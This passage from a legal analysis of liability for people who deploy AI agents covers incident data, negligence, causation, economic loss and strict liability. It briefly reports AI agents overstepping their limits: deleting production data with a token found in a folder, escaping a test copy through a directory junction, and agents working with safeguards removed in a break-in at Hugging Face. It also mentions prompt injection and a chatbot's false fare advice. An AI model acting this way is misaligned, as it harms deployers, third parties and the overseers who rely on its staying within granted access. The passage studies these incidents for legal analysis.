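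Insurers have a direct interest in these numbers. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a plan for insuring agents, explains why the numbers are hard to get. Many disputes end in private settlements, and lawsuits often finish months or years after the incident. Agents can also produce plausible but wrong work that goes unnoticed, so there may be no claim.

Severity ratings are a poor measure of financial loss. Al Hasan and Biswas rated 326 of their 547 failures as high or critical, on a scale that counts how hard the damage is to repair as well as how bad it is. In one failure rated critical, a developer asked Claude Code to set up a small database, and it chose one that cost $375 a month. He noticed six months later, after running up about $2,400 in cloud charges for something that should have cost around $30. A single successful extortion could cost a thousand times as much and get the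 same rating.

Wang, Zhu and colleagues point out that the two collections they used don't record who bore the loss, which affects which legal rules apply. A deployer whose agent wipes his files may have a claim against the product's maker, but rules that make deployers pay for harm to others wouldn't apply to his loss. Those rules matter for people like the gym member in one of their cases. Someone else's agent removed the member from a waiting list while exploring the gym's booking system, and couldn't restore the place. If nine in ten accidents hurt only the deployer, deployer liability would matter much less than the raw counts suggest.

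### Why a count of incidents can give the wrong answer

An invented example shows how much depends on the missing loss figures. Suppose careless deployers cause 90 incidents in a year, with an average loss of $20,000, and malicious deployers cause 10, with an average loss of $50,000. The careless group causes $1.8 million in losses and the malicious group $500,000. Carelessness accounts for 90% of the incidents and 78% of the losses, so it seems to be the bigger problem on either measure.

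One more malicious incident, with a loss of $10 million, would raise the malicious total to $10.5 million. Careless deployers would still cause 89% of the incidents, but their share of the losses would fall to 15%. An added loss of just over $1.3 million would be enough to make the malicious total larger than the careless one.

Short records are particularly misleading because a $10 million loss may not happen every year. In the example, the two groups would do equal damage in the long run if such a loss occurred about once every eight years. At that rate, a two-year record, slightly longer than the 22 months ROGUE-AI covers, would have about a three in four chance of containing no such loss. Somebody reading a record without one would wrongly conclude that carelessness does more than three times as much damage as malice.

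The rare, very large loss could also be an accident. If so, the typical accident would be as poor a guide to total accidental damage as the typical theft is to total theft. The published records are too short and too vague about money to show whether very large losses are mostly malicious.

The counts are still useful. A company choosing which safeguard to install first should probably care a lot about the most common mistakes, especially those that are cheap to prevent. The total cost of claims matters more to an insurer setting a premium or a legislature deciding how much insurance deployers must carry, because one enormous claim can cost more than all the small ones.

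### Reports that would settle the question

Better incident reports would start with what the agent did and what it could access. Ezell and colleagues propose that developers and deployers keep full activity logs, including the instructions the agent received, its written reasoning and its actions. Developers and deployers would also record each tool the agent used and how it got access, for example with the user's own password. Investigators could see the sensitive parts of these records on request, but published reports would omit them.

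How long companies keep the logs also matters. When Ezell and colleagues wrote in 2025, Anthropic stored inputs and outputs for 30 days by default. The developer with the $2,400 cloud bill took six months to notice, and the company could have deleted its copy by then.

These logs would help to explain the agent's behaviour, but a judgment about care also needs facts about the deployer. A report should record whether the deployer had a backup that the agent couldn't reach, whether the product showed a warning, whether someone had switched off an approval step, and whether the same thing had happened before. It should also record the deployer's training, because otherwise the dispute about non-experts will continue.

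Other proposals would add more fields to the form. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026), which draws on 23 experts from universities and industry, recommends that reports cover an agent's autonomy, its memory, the tasks it delegates and its interactions with other agents. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* includes the estimated loss. Wang, Zhu and colleagues would add whether there was a checkpoint, how many actions the agent took after the last human input, whether anyone could undo the result and who was harmed. Completing every field would burden a small business, so a short form for small losses and a long one for large losses might work better.

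Voluntary reports can't show how often incidents happen, even if the forms are perfect. NASA runs a voluntary reporting system for aviation, and Kumar and colleagues note that NASA itself warns against using it to estimate how often problems occur. Hoffmann recommends mandatory reporting. The EU's AI Act already requires providers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents, but they would probably never hear about a shop's deleted customer list, and it would be even less likely to count as serious.

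A random survey of deployers could fill much of that gap. If researchers surveyed 10,000 deployers and 1% had suffered or caused a loss in the past year, the researchers would find about 100 incidents and could estimate the rate to within roughly 0.2 percentage points. The survey would include deployers who never told a journalist about their losses, as long as they had noticed the damage. If researchers also asked what each agent could access and whether it needed approval, they could compare careful deployers with careless ones directly. A panel could then judge the deployer's care in each case without knowing how large the loss was, since people tend to find a risk more obvious once they know it ended badly.

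A survey wouldn't work for criminals, who have no reason to answer, and it would usually miss a rare $10 million loss. The best sources on malicious deployers are probably their victims, the police and the AI companies that ban their accounts. The FBI's loss figures would be more useful if its complaint form had separate questions about deepfakes, chatbots and agents, even if many victims couldn't tell which was used. AI companies could publish, using shared definitions, how many accounts run agents and how many they ban for using agents maliciously. Insurers could add data on large claims involving negligent or malicious deployers.

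Companies will have reasonable objections to reporting incidents. The experts in *Beyond Predictable Paths* worried that reports could leak confidential information and that attackers might target the reporting system itself. A detailed account of how an agent reached a production database also shows others how to reach it. Reporting to a regulator or an insurer, with only totals made public, would avoid most of that risk. The totals would have to count careless and malicious deployers in the same way and include the money lost, which no existing dataset does.

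## Negligence and the duty of care

The incident records rarely show whether a deployer was careless, so courts will have to decide that case by case. In the United States and other common-law countries, they will usually apply negligence law, under which people who fail to take reasonable care must pay for the resulting harm. *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (Ramakrishnan, 2026) points out that ordinary negligence is the only kind of tort liability that clearly applies to AI developers today. The same is probably true of most deployers.

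A victim who sues a deployer normally has to prove four things:

- Duty: the deployer had a legal duty to take care not to cause this kind of harm to people in the victim's position.
- Breach: the deployer took less care than a reasonable person would have taken.
- Causation: the harm would not have happened without that failure, and it was the kind of harm that made the conduct careless.
- Damage: the victim suffered a loss that the law recognises.

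A duty of care is usually easy to establish when somebody is hurt or their property is damaged. An article in Lawfare explains that people and companies owe this duty to everyone their activities foreseeably put at risk, even without a contract. A landlord who lets an AI agent control a building's heating therefore owes it to his tenants and to guests he has never heard of. It's less clear what a deployer owes to someone whose files the agent deletes, because American courts disagree about whether data counts as property.

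The damage requirement rules out claims over near misses. A deployer who leaves a powerful token in a readable folder for a year owes no damages if no harm results. If harm does result and the victim was also careless, for example by keeping no backup, most American courts reduce the award.

### Inexperience is no excuse

A deployer can do their honest best and still be negligent. The classic authority is an English case, *Vaughan v Menlove* (1837). Menlove had built a haystack near the edge of his land, and people warned him for weeks that it might heat up and catch fire. He said he would chance it. The stack caught fire and destroyed Vaughan's cottages. Menlove's lawyers argued that he had acted honestly and to the best of his judgment, but the court held him to the care of a person of ordinary prudence, because a standard that varied with each defendant's intelligence would be too vague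 to apply.

Courts don't lower the standard of care for beginners. In *Nettleship v Weston* (1971), the English Court of Appeal held a learner driver on her third lesson to the standard of a competent driver. So a deployer whose agent deletes another firm's records can't escape liability just by saying they didn't know what an API token was.

The standard depends on the job, however. In *Wells v Cooper* (1958), a householder had fitted a door handle that came off in a visitor's hand, and the visitor fell. The court compared the householder with a reasonably competent carpenter doing a small job at home, rather than a professional working under contract, and the householder won. By analogy, a court would probably expect little technical skill from someone whose agent sorts her own mail. It would expect more from the owner of a firm that stores other businesses' bookings, because a competent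 person running such a system would keep a separate backup. An owner who can't meet that standard can hire someone who can, or keep the agent away from the live data.

American courts expect people who know more than average to use what they know, so special skill makes the standard of care stricter. If Grigorev, who teaches Terraform, had let an agent destroy a client's database with it, he would have had a weaker excuse than someone with no technical training.

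Negligence law doesn't give deployers a checklist. Under California's standard jury instruction, which Ramakrishnan quotes, jurors decide how "a reasonably careful person" would have acted in the defendant's situation. Two juries could easily disagree about whether a reasonable founder in Crane's position would have checked what his token could do.

### Common practice can also be careless

Deployers may also argue that they followed common practice. The best-known answer comes from the case of the *T.J. Hooper*, a tugboat. In March 1928 it and another tug were towing coal barges along the American east coast when a storm sank two of the barges. Neither tug had a working radio, so the crews missed forecasts that would have sent them into harbour. Most tug companies didn't supply radios at the time. In 1932 Judge Learned Hand still found the tugs at fault, because radios were cheap and a whole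 industry can be too slow to adopt a useful device.

Switching off an agent's approval prompts on a system that holds customers' records could be unreasonable even if many programmers do it. So could putting an OpenClaw control panel on the public internet, even though Censys found thousands of them there.

Common practice still counts as evidence, and sometimes it helps the victim. Programmers normally keep test data separate from live data, so a professional who gave an agent access to both would struggle to argue that separating them was too much trouble.

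### Weighing a precaution against the harm it prevents

Hand later wrote the best-known test for whether someone should have taken a precaution. In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a barge broke loose in New York harbour and sank while the employee who should have been on board was ashore. Hand compared the burden of the precaution (B) with the probability of an accident (P) multiplied by the size of the loss (L). Leaving the precaution out is negligent if

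B < P × L.

Few precautions remove a risk completely, so P should be the amount by which the precaution reduces the probability.

Suppose a firm lets an agent work on its customers' records. Having an employee approve each deletion would cost $2,000 a year in staff time and cut the yearly chance of a $500,000 loss to customers from 1% to 0.1%. The expected loss would fall from $5,000 a year to $500. Because this $4,500 reduction is greater than the $2,000 cost, the firm is negligent if it doesn't require approval.

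The answer can change when the facts change slightly:

| Situation | Yearly chance of loss without the step | Yearly chance with it | Expected harm avoided | Is it negligent to omit a $2,000 step? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employee reads each request | 1% | 0.1% | $4,500 | Yes |
| Tired employee approves most requests unread | 1% | 0.7% | $1,500 | No |
| Firm has already restricted the agent's token | 0.2% | 0.02% | $900 | No |

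In the second row, the firm may still be negligent for another reason, such as failing to keep a $300 backup. The third row shows why a careful deployer doesn't need every available precaution. If restricting the token costs $100 and cuts the risk from 1% to 0.2%, the firm should do that first. The confirmation step is then no longer worth its price.

The example also shows how negligence law changes the firm's incentives. Without any liability, the firm would pay $2,000 for a step that benefits only its customers. Under negligence, omitting the step exposes it to $5,000 a year in expected damages, so it saves $3,000 by being careful. If it takes the step and the 0.1% accident happens anyway, it owes nothing and the customers bear the loss. (Strict liability would put that remaining loss on the firm.)

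Courts rarely have figures like these, and for agents they can't get them from the incident records. The formula is most useful when one side of the comparison is much larger than the other. For example, moving a token out of a folder the agent can read takes a minute, so even a very small chance of a serious loss justifies it.

### Proving that the carelessness caused the loss

A victim must show that the careless part of the deployer's conduct caused her loss. In the example, the confirmation step would have prevented nine out of ten losses. A victim can't prove with certainty that it would have prevented hers, but civil courts normally require her to show only that this is more likely than not.

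A victim might prove this without such figures by using reconstructions like those by Wang and colleagues. If the rates in their tests (harm in at least 18% of sessions with the hazard and at most 1% without it) applied to a real deployment, the hazard would account for about 94% of the losses that occurred while it was present. An expert could rerun the deployer's own set-up in the same way if someone had kept the logs and the same model version was still available.

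Ramakrishnan shows that American courts often relax the requirement to prove causation when strict proof would defeat a class of plausible claims. In *Zuchowicz v. United States* (1998), a federal appeals court held that if conduct is negligent because it makes a particular accident more likely, and that accident happens, a court can infer that the negligence caused it. This rule fits well when a deployer gives an agent needless power to delete files and the agent then deletes them. *Liability for AI Agents* (Herbosch, 2025) compares the problem of proving causation to medical malpractice, where courts often don't know whether a patient would have recovered with proper treatment. Herbosch concludes that tort law needs to be adjusted for AI agents but not replaced.

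Causation is harder to establish when the agent's own choices come between the instruction and the harm. In *Operational Agency*, Mukherjee and Chang (2026) imagine a user who asks an agent for a report on market trends. The agent creates other agents, which copy large amounts of copyrighted material. Mukherjee and Chang argue that the user's instruction is too general, and too remote from the copying, to make the user directly liable under existing doctrine.

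Direct liability for copyright infringement requires a deliberate act of copying. A negligence claim could instead focus on what the user failed to do, such as limiting which sites the agents could visit. Yao lists facts that would matter here, including how much control the person had, what they had authorised and how far the agent departed from that.

### Lending an agent to the wrong person

A person can also be negligent by giving a dangerous thing to someone they know, or have reason to know, is likely to misuse it. Lawyers call this negligent entrustment. The usual example is lending a car to a drunk friend. The lender is liable for their own decision to lend the car, in addition to any liability the driver has.

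The rule matters less inside a company, because an employer generally answers for its employees' negligence at work anyway. It could matter more for a consultant who installs a powerful agent for a client, connects it to the client's payment account and leaves, knowing that the client doesn't understand it. If the agent then pays out money belonging to the client's customers, they could claim that the consultant should never have handed it over in that state. (The courts developed the rule for physical things, so the consultant would probably argue that it doesn't cover software.)

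Ramakrishnan notes that courts have refused to make car dealers check whether their customers have driving licences. A company that sells a coding agent to the public online is therefore unlikely to be liable just because some of its customers are beginners. It would be more likely to be liable if its support staff helped a customer connect the agent to a production database after he told them he didn't know what one was.

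When a deployer gives an agent a password, negligent supervision may be a closer analogy than entrustment, which traditionally requires the recipient to be a person. Ramakrishnan cites *Moore Charitable Foundation v. PJT Partners* (2023), in which New York's highest court allowed outsiders to sue an investment bank whose employee had defrauded them, because the bank knew or should have known that he might do so. By the same reasoning, a deployer who had already seen an agent ignore its instructions would have less excuse for leaving it unsupervised.

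### When a criminal takes advantage

A deployer can still be liable for negligence when a criminal hijacks its agent or steals the agent's access keys. If a removal firm leaves a client's front door open and a burglar walks in, the firm is negligent because people lock doors to keep burglars out. American law generally applies this principle when conduct was careless because of the risk of crime.

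The principle has limits. American courts have long disagreed about whether owners who leave their keys in a car are liable when a thief steals it and crashes. The outcome depends largely on how likely the theft was and on the owner's connection to the person who was hurt.

The case for liability is strong when a company deploys an agent that can both read email from strangers and send out customers' files. Prompt injection is a well-known danger, the customers gave the company their data, and the company could have kept the two abilities apart. A negligence claim would be much weaker against the businesses whose stolen API keys the French-speaking activist used to attack political organisations, because those businesses had no dealings with the victims and the activist could probably have found other keys.

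### Losses of money alone, and the Air Canada case

Negligence law, like product liability, protects people much less when they lose only time or money. Pure economic loss is a financial loss that doesn't follow from an injury to the victim or damage to the victim's property. In *Robins Dry Dock & Repair Co. v. Flint* (1927), a dock company damaged a ship's propeller, and the people who had hired the ship lost the use of it during the repairs. The US Supreme Court rejected their claim against the company. Courts reject such claims partly because they worry that a single mistake could otherwise lead to claims from an unlimited number of people.

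This is a serious obstacle for people affected by the PocketOS deletion. The rental firms might have a claim under their contracts with PocketOS, depending on the terms. A traveller who arrived on Saturday, found no car and paid for a taxi had no contract with PocketOS. She could complain to the rental firm but would probably have no negligence claim against PocketOS, however careless it had been.

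Ramakrishnan gives another example that fits badly configured agents. An agent repeatedly enters somebody's online database without damaging it, and the owner spends a lot of money investigating. Ramakrishnan concludes that existing tort law gives the owner no remedy.

An exception covers people who reasonably rely on information from someone with whom they have a special relationship. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), Jake Moffatt asked the airline's website chatbot about fares after a grandmother's death. The chatbot wrongly replied that customers could apply for the reduced bereavement fare after travelling, and Air Canada refused the refund.

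A small-claims tribunal in British Columbia found Air Canada liable for negligent misrepresentation and ordered it to pay about C$812, including interest and fees. The tribunal rejected the airline's suggestion that its chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. It also saw no reason why a customer should have to check one part of the airline's website against another.

*Moffatt* is the case people cite most often on deployers, but it has limited weight because it doesn't bind other courts and the chatbot only gave information. The decision supports the view that a company is responsible for what its automated system tells customers, but it gives little guidance on what precautions a company should take before letting an agent delete or buy things.

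According to *AI and Liability* (Schneier, 2026), a German court took a similar approach in June 2026 when it held Google liable for false AI summaries in its search results and rejected the defence that users could check for themselves. Google both built and ran that system, so the ruling doesn't show how a court would treat a small business using someone else's model.

### Ramakrishnan's defence of negligence

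Many legal scholars think negligence is a poor fit for AI and prefer stricter rules. Ramakrishnan, who teaches law at Yale, disagrees. He is writing about developers of foundation models, the large general-purpose models that agents run on.

He argues first that negligence is flexible. Nobody can list every way a general-purpose model might do harm, but a duty to take reasonable care can cover them all, including harm from internal tests or the theft of a model. A product liability claim may fail in those two cases because the company never sold anything.

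He also argues that negligence lets a court weigh benefits to other people against the risk of harm. Suppose a model teaches programming so well that a beginner learns enough to break into a cryptocurrency wallet. If the developer had to pay for every such crime, it might stop offering the lessons, even though they help thousands of honest students.

This second argument is weaker for deployers. A developer's model may benefit millions of people who pay the developer little or nothing, whereas a shop that uses an agent to do its accounts keeps most of the benefit itself. Making the shop pay for more of the harm would be less likely to deprive the public of something valuable. The first argument still applies well to deployers, because they also use agents for many different kinds of jobs.

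Ramakrishnan accepts that negligence law needs changes. Victims can rarely find out what happened inside a developer's company, and many of the experts who could help them have worked for the leading developers or depend on them for access to models. He therefore proposes a malfunction doctrine for negligence, like the one in product liability. If a model behaved in a clearly flawed way, the victim could take the case to a jury without any other evidence that the developer had been careless. A model might count as malfunctioning if it did something that would be a serious crime or intentional tort if a human did it, or if it violated a clear safety expectation. A stronger version would make the developer prove that it had taken care.

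Applying this to deployers could be unfair. When an agent misbehaves, the fault may lie in the model, and a jury can infer little from the misbehaviour alone about how carefully the deployer set up the agent. Several parties could have prevented the deletion at PocketOS, for example. A more modest rule would suit deployers better. It would require a deployer who controls the logs and settings to produce them, and let a jury draw its own conclusions if they were missing without good reason.

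Ramakrishnan also thinks courts should widen the duty of care by requiring developers to take care not to release agents that commit what would be fraud or another intentional wrong if a person did it. He suggests narrower duties might suit others in the supply chain. Under present law, he writes, a developer whose agent defrauds a stranger is in much the same position as a stock trader whose escaped parrot chatters about the markets. If someone overhears the parrot, buys shares and loses money, the trader owes them nothing.

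### How liability can discourage people from looking for risks

Ramakrishnan's most serious warning is that every form of liability might give a selfish company a reason not to test its models. If tests reveal a danger, a victim may be able to use the results to show that the model can cause the harm and that the company knew, which could lead to punitive damages. He thinks this incentive is especially worrying for AI because society depends on the developers themselves to discover many of the risks.

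Deployers have a smaller version of the same problem. Suppose a consultant tells a firm in writing that its agent's token can delete live data, and the firm does nothing. If the agent later deletes a customer's records, the firm may have been reckless, whereas a firm that never hired the consultant would look merely negligent. Detailed logs can also help a victim prove what happened, so a cynical deployer might switch them off.

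The objective standard removes some of this incentive, because ignorance doesn't excuse a firm that should have checked. Careful records can also protect a deployer who did take precautions. For developers, Ramakrishnan suggests that legislatures could add damages if a company failed to discover and disclose a harm it had caused. He doubts that changes like this would be enough, and wants regulation that forces developers to investigate risks before anyone is hurt. Legislatures could also add damages against a business that deployed an agent and deliberately kept no logs, though this would be excessive for someone running an agent at home.

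### Can deployers foresee what an agent will do?

People are negligent only if they could reasonably have foreseen a risk. Andrew Selbst, in *Negligence and AI's Human Users* (2020), argues that this makes negligence law a poor fit for many people who use AI. A doctor who relies on a diagnostic system may know that it is sometimes wrong but have no way to tell which answers are wrong. Telling her to watch it more closely may not help, because people are bad at supervising a system that is nearly always right. Selbst concludes that if society decides AI is too useful to give up, it will probably need a way to compensate victims without finding fault.

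He was writing before language-model agents became common, and his argument is strongest where the only possible precaution is to notice an error. An agent's deployer can usually take other precautions. Crane couldn't have predicted that the agent would go looking for a token while fixing a login problem, but a backup stored somewhere else would have protected against that mistake and many others. To see the need for one, he only had to foresee that an agent with access to files might damage them.

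*Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint et al., 2026) cites court decisions from several countries for the rule that a defendant must be able to foresee the kind of harm, but not the exact way it comes about. The paper argues that published incidents have put deployers on notice that agents may exceed their instructions and do irreversible damage. It would extend this to directors who don't know that their staff use agents, on the grounds that such use is widespread and a director ought to find out. Blycha and colleagues also propose a system for registering and controlling agents, so they have some interest in concluding that responsible organisations need one.

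In *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable*, Abungu (2026) expects developers to argue that an injury was unforeseeable because the chain of events was new or obscure, and he thinks courts should reject that argument. In his view, they should recognise duties for whole categories of cases, and keep liability from spreading too far by considering the particular facts when they decide on breach and causation.

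Ramakrishnan argues that courts can judge AI models even if the models are opaque. In negligent supervision cases, he writes, courts look at an employer's training and overall accident rates and don't need to understand the employee's brain. A court could similarly examine the permissions a deployer granted and the warnings it received, without working out why the model ran one command rather than another.

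Selbst's objection still applies to some agents. If a deployer gives a reliable agent only the access it needs and the agent misreads one figure in a thousand invoices, the deployer may have had no other reasonable precaution to take. The Windows directory junction that led Claude Code out of a test copy may also have been too obscure for an ordinary user to anticipate.

In October 2026 a practising lawyer, Donald Hawthorne, raised a broader doubt. Hawthorne, in *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*, questions whether negligence is an adequate framework if reasonable care can't eliminate the risk that agents pose to third parties. (Strict liability is the usual answer to that worry.)

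### A proposal to protect end users

In *Whodunit?*, Pearson proposes a "negligence shield" so that end users of AI would not be liable for carelessness. People who intentionally or recklessly use AI to commit a tort or crime would still be liable. He argues that AI is too complex and changes too quickly for ordinary people to understand. The shield would make people less afraid to use AI and give AI companies a reason to detect and filter out careless uses.

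In one example, an elderly blogger's AI tool invents a scandal about a real person. The blogger believes the story, publishes it and faces defamation lawsuits. It's easy to sympathise with the blogger, particularly if they didn't know the tool could make things up.

The shield fits agents less well. Pearson mainly discusses chatbots and image generators, whose users often only type a request. Someone who sets up an agent also decides what it can reach, and the developer may not know about a spare token in a folder or a missing backup. Under the shield, if a florist's agent deleted a supplier's records, the supplier could sue only the developer, and would lose if the developer had been careful. The florist could easily have withheld the access but would have had no legal reason to do so.

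Pearson's exception for recklessness also gives users a reason not to read the warnings, since a user who reads and ignores them could be liable, while one who never reads them would not be.

A narrower liability shield might be fairer. It could protect people who use a consumer agent only until they expand its default permissions or switch off its safeguards. Ordinary negligence law may already produce a similar result, since a reasonable lay user can usually assume that a product's default settings are safe.

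### The law at the end of 2026

No court seems to have decided yet whether a deployer was negligent in how it ran an AI agent. In a related discrimination case, *Mobley v. Workday* (2024), a federal judge in California allowed a claim that Workday, whose AI screens job applicants, had acted as the employers' agent in the legal sense. The ruling decided only that the claim could continue.

California's lawsuit against the OpenAI Foundation over the break-in at Hugging Face, filed on 16 November 2026, could prove more relevant. According to Blycha and colleagues, the state alleges that OpenAI endangered the public by developing and testing powerful models without adequate safeguards and monitoring, and misled people about their safety. Because OpenAI was also the deployer, the court might discuss what precautions someone running agents should take, though its judgment would probably be less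 useful for deciding what to expect of a small business.

California's AB 316, which took effect in January 2026, bars defendants from arguing that an AI system caused the harm autonomously, a defence much like the one Air Canada tried. A deployer can still argue that the harm was unforeseeable, that something else caused it or that another party was at fault. The law therefore doesn't make deployers liable without negligence.

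Colorado tried to regulate deployers more directly. Its 2024 AI Act would have required them to take reasonable care to protect people from discrimination by AI systems in important decisions, such as those about jobs and loans. The state never implemented the Act, and on 14 May 2026 replaced it with SB 26-189 (LawFuel, *Colorado’s AI Act Is Dead. Long Live Colorado’s AI Act*, 2026). Zweifel-Keegan describes the new law as narrower. Crosman's *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks* (2026) explains that a bank will have to disclose its use of AI in decisions that affect customers. If it refuses someone a loan, it must show them the data the AI used and let them correct mistakes.

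The new law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but its enforcement is uncertain. Mills (2026), in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit*, reports that enforcement is suspended after Elon Musk's xAI challenged the earlier Act in court. The attorney general's October draft rules nevertheless kept the January date. Crenshaw (2026), in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, quotes the attorney general's plan to focus on "egregious and intentional violations" while businesses adapt, but complains that the plan isn't binding. If the attorney general keeps to it, careless deployers will face little risk of enforcement at first. Even if enforced, the law wouldn't cover an accident like the one at PocketOS, because the agent wasn't making a decision about a person.

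The EU's AI Act also imposes duties on deployers, but mainly on those using systems it classes as high-risk, such as software for choosing job candidates or assessing credit. They must follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system, keep its logs for at least six months, and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. If they have reason to think the system presents a serious risk, they must suspend its use and tell the provider.

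These duties were to start in August 2026, but the EU has postponed them. According to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, July 2026), they will now start on 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists, including recruitment and credit, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices.

Even then, these duties won't apply to many deployers in this debate. The Act doesn't treat people as deployers when they use AI for personal, non-professional purposes, and an ordinary coding or email agent isn't normally high-risk. The Act also doesn't give victims a right to damages, although a national court might treat a breach of it as evidence of carelessness. A company that let an untrained employee supervise a hiring agent could then find it harder to argue that it had taken reasonable care.

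## Strict liability

A careful deployer's agent can still do damage. Negligence law leaves that loss with the victim, whereas strict liability would make the deployer pay.

American law already applies strict liability to a few activities. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, Weil gives the examples of blasting with dynamite and keeping a pet tiger, where people must compensate anyone they injure even if they took reasonable precautions. He wants the law to treat the development of the most advanced AI in much the same way. It's less clear whether strict liability should also cover people who only run agents, since most of them use agents for work that is closer in risk to bookkeeping than to blasting.

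### What the victim still has to prove

Under strict liability, a victim does not have to prove that the deployer took too little care. She must still show that the rule covers the activity, that the activity caused her loss, and that the law recognises that kind of loss. In a case like PocketOS, nobody would need to argue about whether a reasonable founder would have checked what his token could do.

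Strict liability also makes causation easier to prove, because the victim only has to show that the agent did the damage. Under negligence, she must also link her loss to a careless act. Ramakrishnan describes Weil's worry that a victim who proves a developer skipped a safety test must also prove that the test would have changed the outcome, which is difficult when nobody can trace the connection through the model.

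The victim also has to find the deployer, so strict liability would not have helped the matplotlib maintainer while the agent's operator was anonymous. Courts would probably still reject most claims from people who lost only money or time, like the traveller who arrived to find no rental car. A victim who was careless herself may recover less, or nothing.

### The test for abnormally dangerous activities

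American courts impose strict liability on activities they consider abnormally dangerous. The *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, in its 2010 volume on physical and emotional harm, sets two conditions:

- The activity creates a foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone involved takes reasonable care.
- The activity is not in common usage.

Blasting meets both requirements for strict liability, but running an ordinary agent probably meets neither. An agent that sorts mail or fixes a website poses little risk of physical harm if its deployer limits its access and keeps a backup. "Physical harm" here means injury to people or damage to land and tangible things, so a deleted database may not count.

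The second condition excludes more than it seems to. *The Mistaken Restriction of Strict Liability to Uncommon Activities* (Shavell, 2018) explains that an activity is common if "a large fraction of the people in the community" do it, as with driving. An activity can also be common if only one company does it but its effects are widespread, as with gas pipelines. Courts have even found firework displays and the transport of hazardous substances to be common. Because so many businesses and hobbyists now run agents, a deployer would have a good chance of persuading a court that running agents is common too.

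The break-in at Hugging Face, the best-known agent incident of the year, is a better candidate for strict liability because very few organisations set hundreds of agents to work on hacking exercises with their safeguards removed. But it might still fail the test. The first condition concerns the risk that remains after reasonable care, and better monitoring would probably have given OpenAI time to stop the attack. The harm was to data and credentials, which also counts against strict liability.

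The outcome depends heavily on how narrowly a court describes the activity. "Running an AI agent" is common, but "letting an AI agent adjust the drug pumps in a hospital" isn't, and it could kill someone. An older version of the test, from the *Restatement (Second)* of 1977, allows for the narrower description by recognising that a usual activity can create unusual risks in particular circumstances. Common usage is only one of the six factors a court weighs under that version.

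Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, thinks the law should drop the common-usage condition. Suppose one person in a town is strictly liable for harm from a dangerous activity. If hundreds of neighbours take it up, the total danger grows, but the condition exempts all of them from strict liability. Shavell found no other country with such a rule. The House of Lords, in an English case about a tannery, *Cambridge Water v. Eastern Counties Leather* (1994), expressly declined to excuse the storage of chemicals just because it was common in the industry. Shavell traces the American condition to the advisers who drafted the first *Restatement* in 1938 and concludes that they invented it.

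If courts followed Shavell, deployers could be strictly liable even after AI agents became common, but only if the activity were dangerous even when done carefully. He wants to keep that condition because strict liability can do little to reduce a risk that care has already removed.

### Precautions that a court can't see

Shavell gives two reasons why strict liability should reduce accidents more than negligence does. One is that courts can judge only some precautions. A court can find out whether a driver was speeding, but rarely how often he checked his mirrors. If he knows this, the threat of a negligence claim gives him no reason to check them more often.

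A court can easily establish that a firm required an employee to approve each deletion by an AI agent, but it will struggle to establish whether the employee read the requests, whether a different model would have made fewer mistakes, or whether the firm should have given the job to a person. A strictly liable firm pays for the accident however careful it was, so it has a reason to consider all three questions. The court needs to establish only what the agent did and how much harm it caused the victim.

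This advantage is probably larger for agents than for most machines, because their deployers make many small decisions about instructions, permissions and supervision. It is smaller when the deployer is not an expert. A florist who has never heard of an API token won't think to restrict one just because she would be liable for the harm.

### The level of activity

The other reason is that negligence law deals with how carefully people do something but mostly ignores how much they do it. *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (Shavell, 1980) first developed this argument. The danger from driving, for example, depends on both how carefully people drive and how many miles they cover.

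The firm in the earlier example used a $2,000 confirmation step to cut the expected harm to its customers from $5,000 a year to $500. If the agent is worth $300 a year to the firm after the cost of that step, the firm keeps it under negligence, because it has taken reasonable care and owes nothing for the remaining accidents. The firm gains $300 a year while its customers lose an average of $500. Under strict liability the firm would have to pay that $500 itself, so it would switch the agent off, and the firm and its customers together would be $200 a year better off.

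The same reasoning applies to how often an agent runs. Suppose another firm earns $700 a year from running its agent once a week, with $100 of expected harm to others. Running it every night would bring in another $300 and add $400 of expected harm. The firm would run it nightly if it were liable only for negligence, but would stick to once a week if it were strictly liable.

In principle, a negligence court could reach the same result by applying Hand's test to the decision to run the agent at all. In the first example, giving up the agent costs $300 and avoids $500 of harm. Ramakrishnan points out that courts sometimes find a whole activity negligent. The Pennsylvania Supreme Court held in *Lance v. Wyeth* (2014) that a drug company can be negligent for selling a drug that is too harmful for anyone to use. But he accepts that few judges would let a jury find a truck driver negligent for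 taking a longer, prettier route, even though the extra miles endanger pedestrians. A firm that runs a carefully supervised agent slightly too often looks much more like the truck driver than the drug company, and a court would rarely know what the agent was worth to the firm.

Strict liability can also stop useful activity, because a deployer who bears all the costs may not receive all the benefits. For example, a volunteer's agent might repair free software for users who benefit but pay the volunteer nothing. In the table, an assumed $500 of expected harm remains each year after reasonable care.

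| Yearly value to the deployer | Yearly value to others | Under negligence | Under strict liability | Best overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $300 | $0 | Runs | Stops | Stop |
| $800 | $0 | Runs | Runs, and pays for the harm | Run |
| $300 | $400 | Runs | Stops | Run |

For the last case, Shavell would keep strict liability and subsidise the activity. With a $400 grant, the volunteer would bring the agent back. Ramakrishnan doubts that governments could set such subsidies well for a technology with so many uses. He thinks the subsidies would work only if they rewarded particular abilities in particular circumstances. His objection matters less for most deployers, who keep more of the benefit than developers do and can charge any customers who also gain.

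### Weil, Vladeck and Henson on who should be strictly liable

Scholars who favour strict liability for AI differ on who should bear it. Weil is mainly concerned with developers of the most advanced models. In a July 2026 manuscript that Ramakrishnan discusses, Weil argues that courts can't find negligence when a model does something that current science can't predict or prevent, because they can't name the precaution the developer should have taken. Ramakrishnan replies that releasing such a model can itself be careless, and that a developer who told a jury the danger was unavoidable would risk punitive damages.

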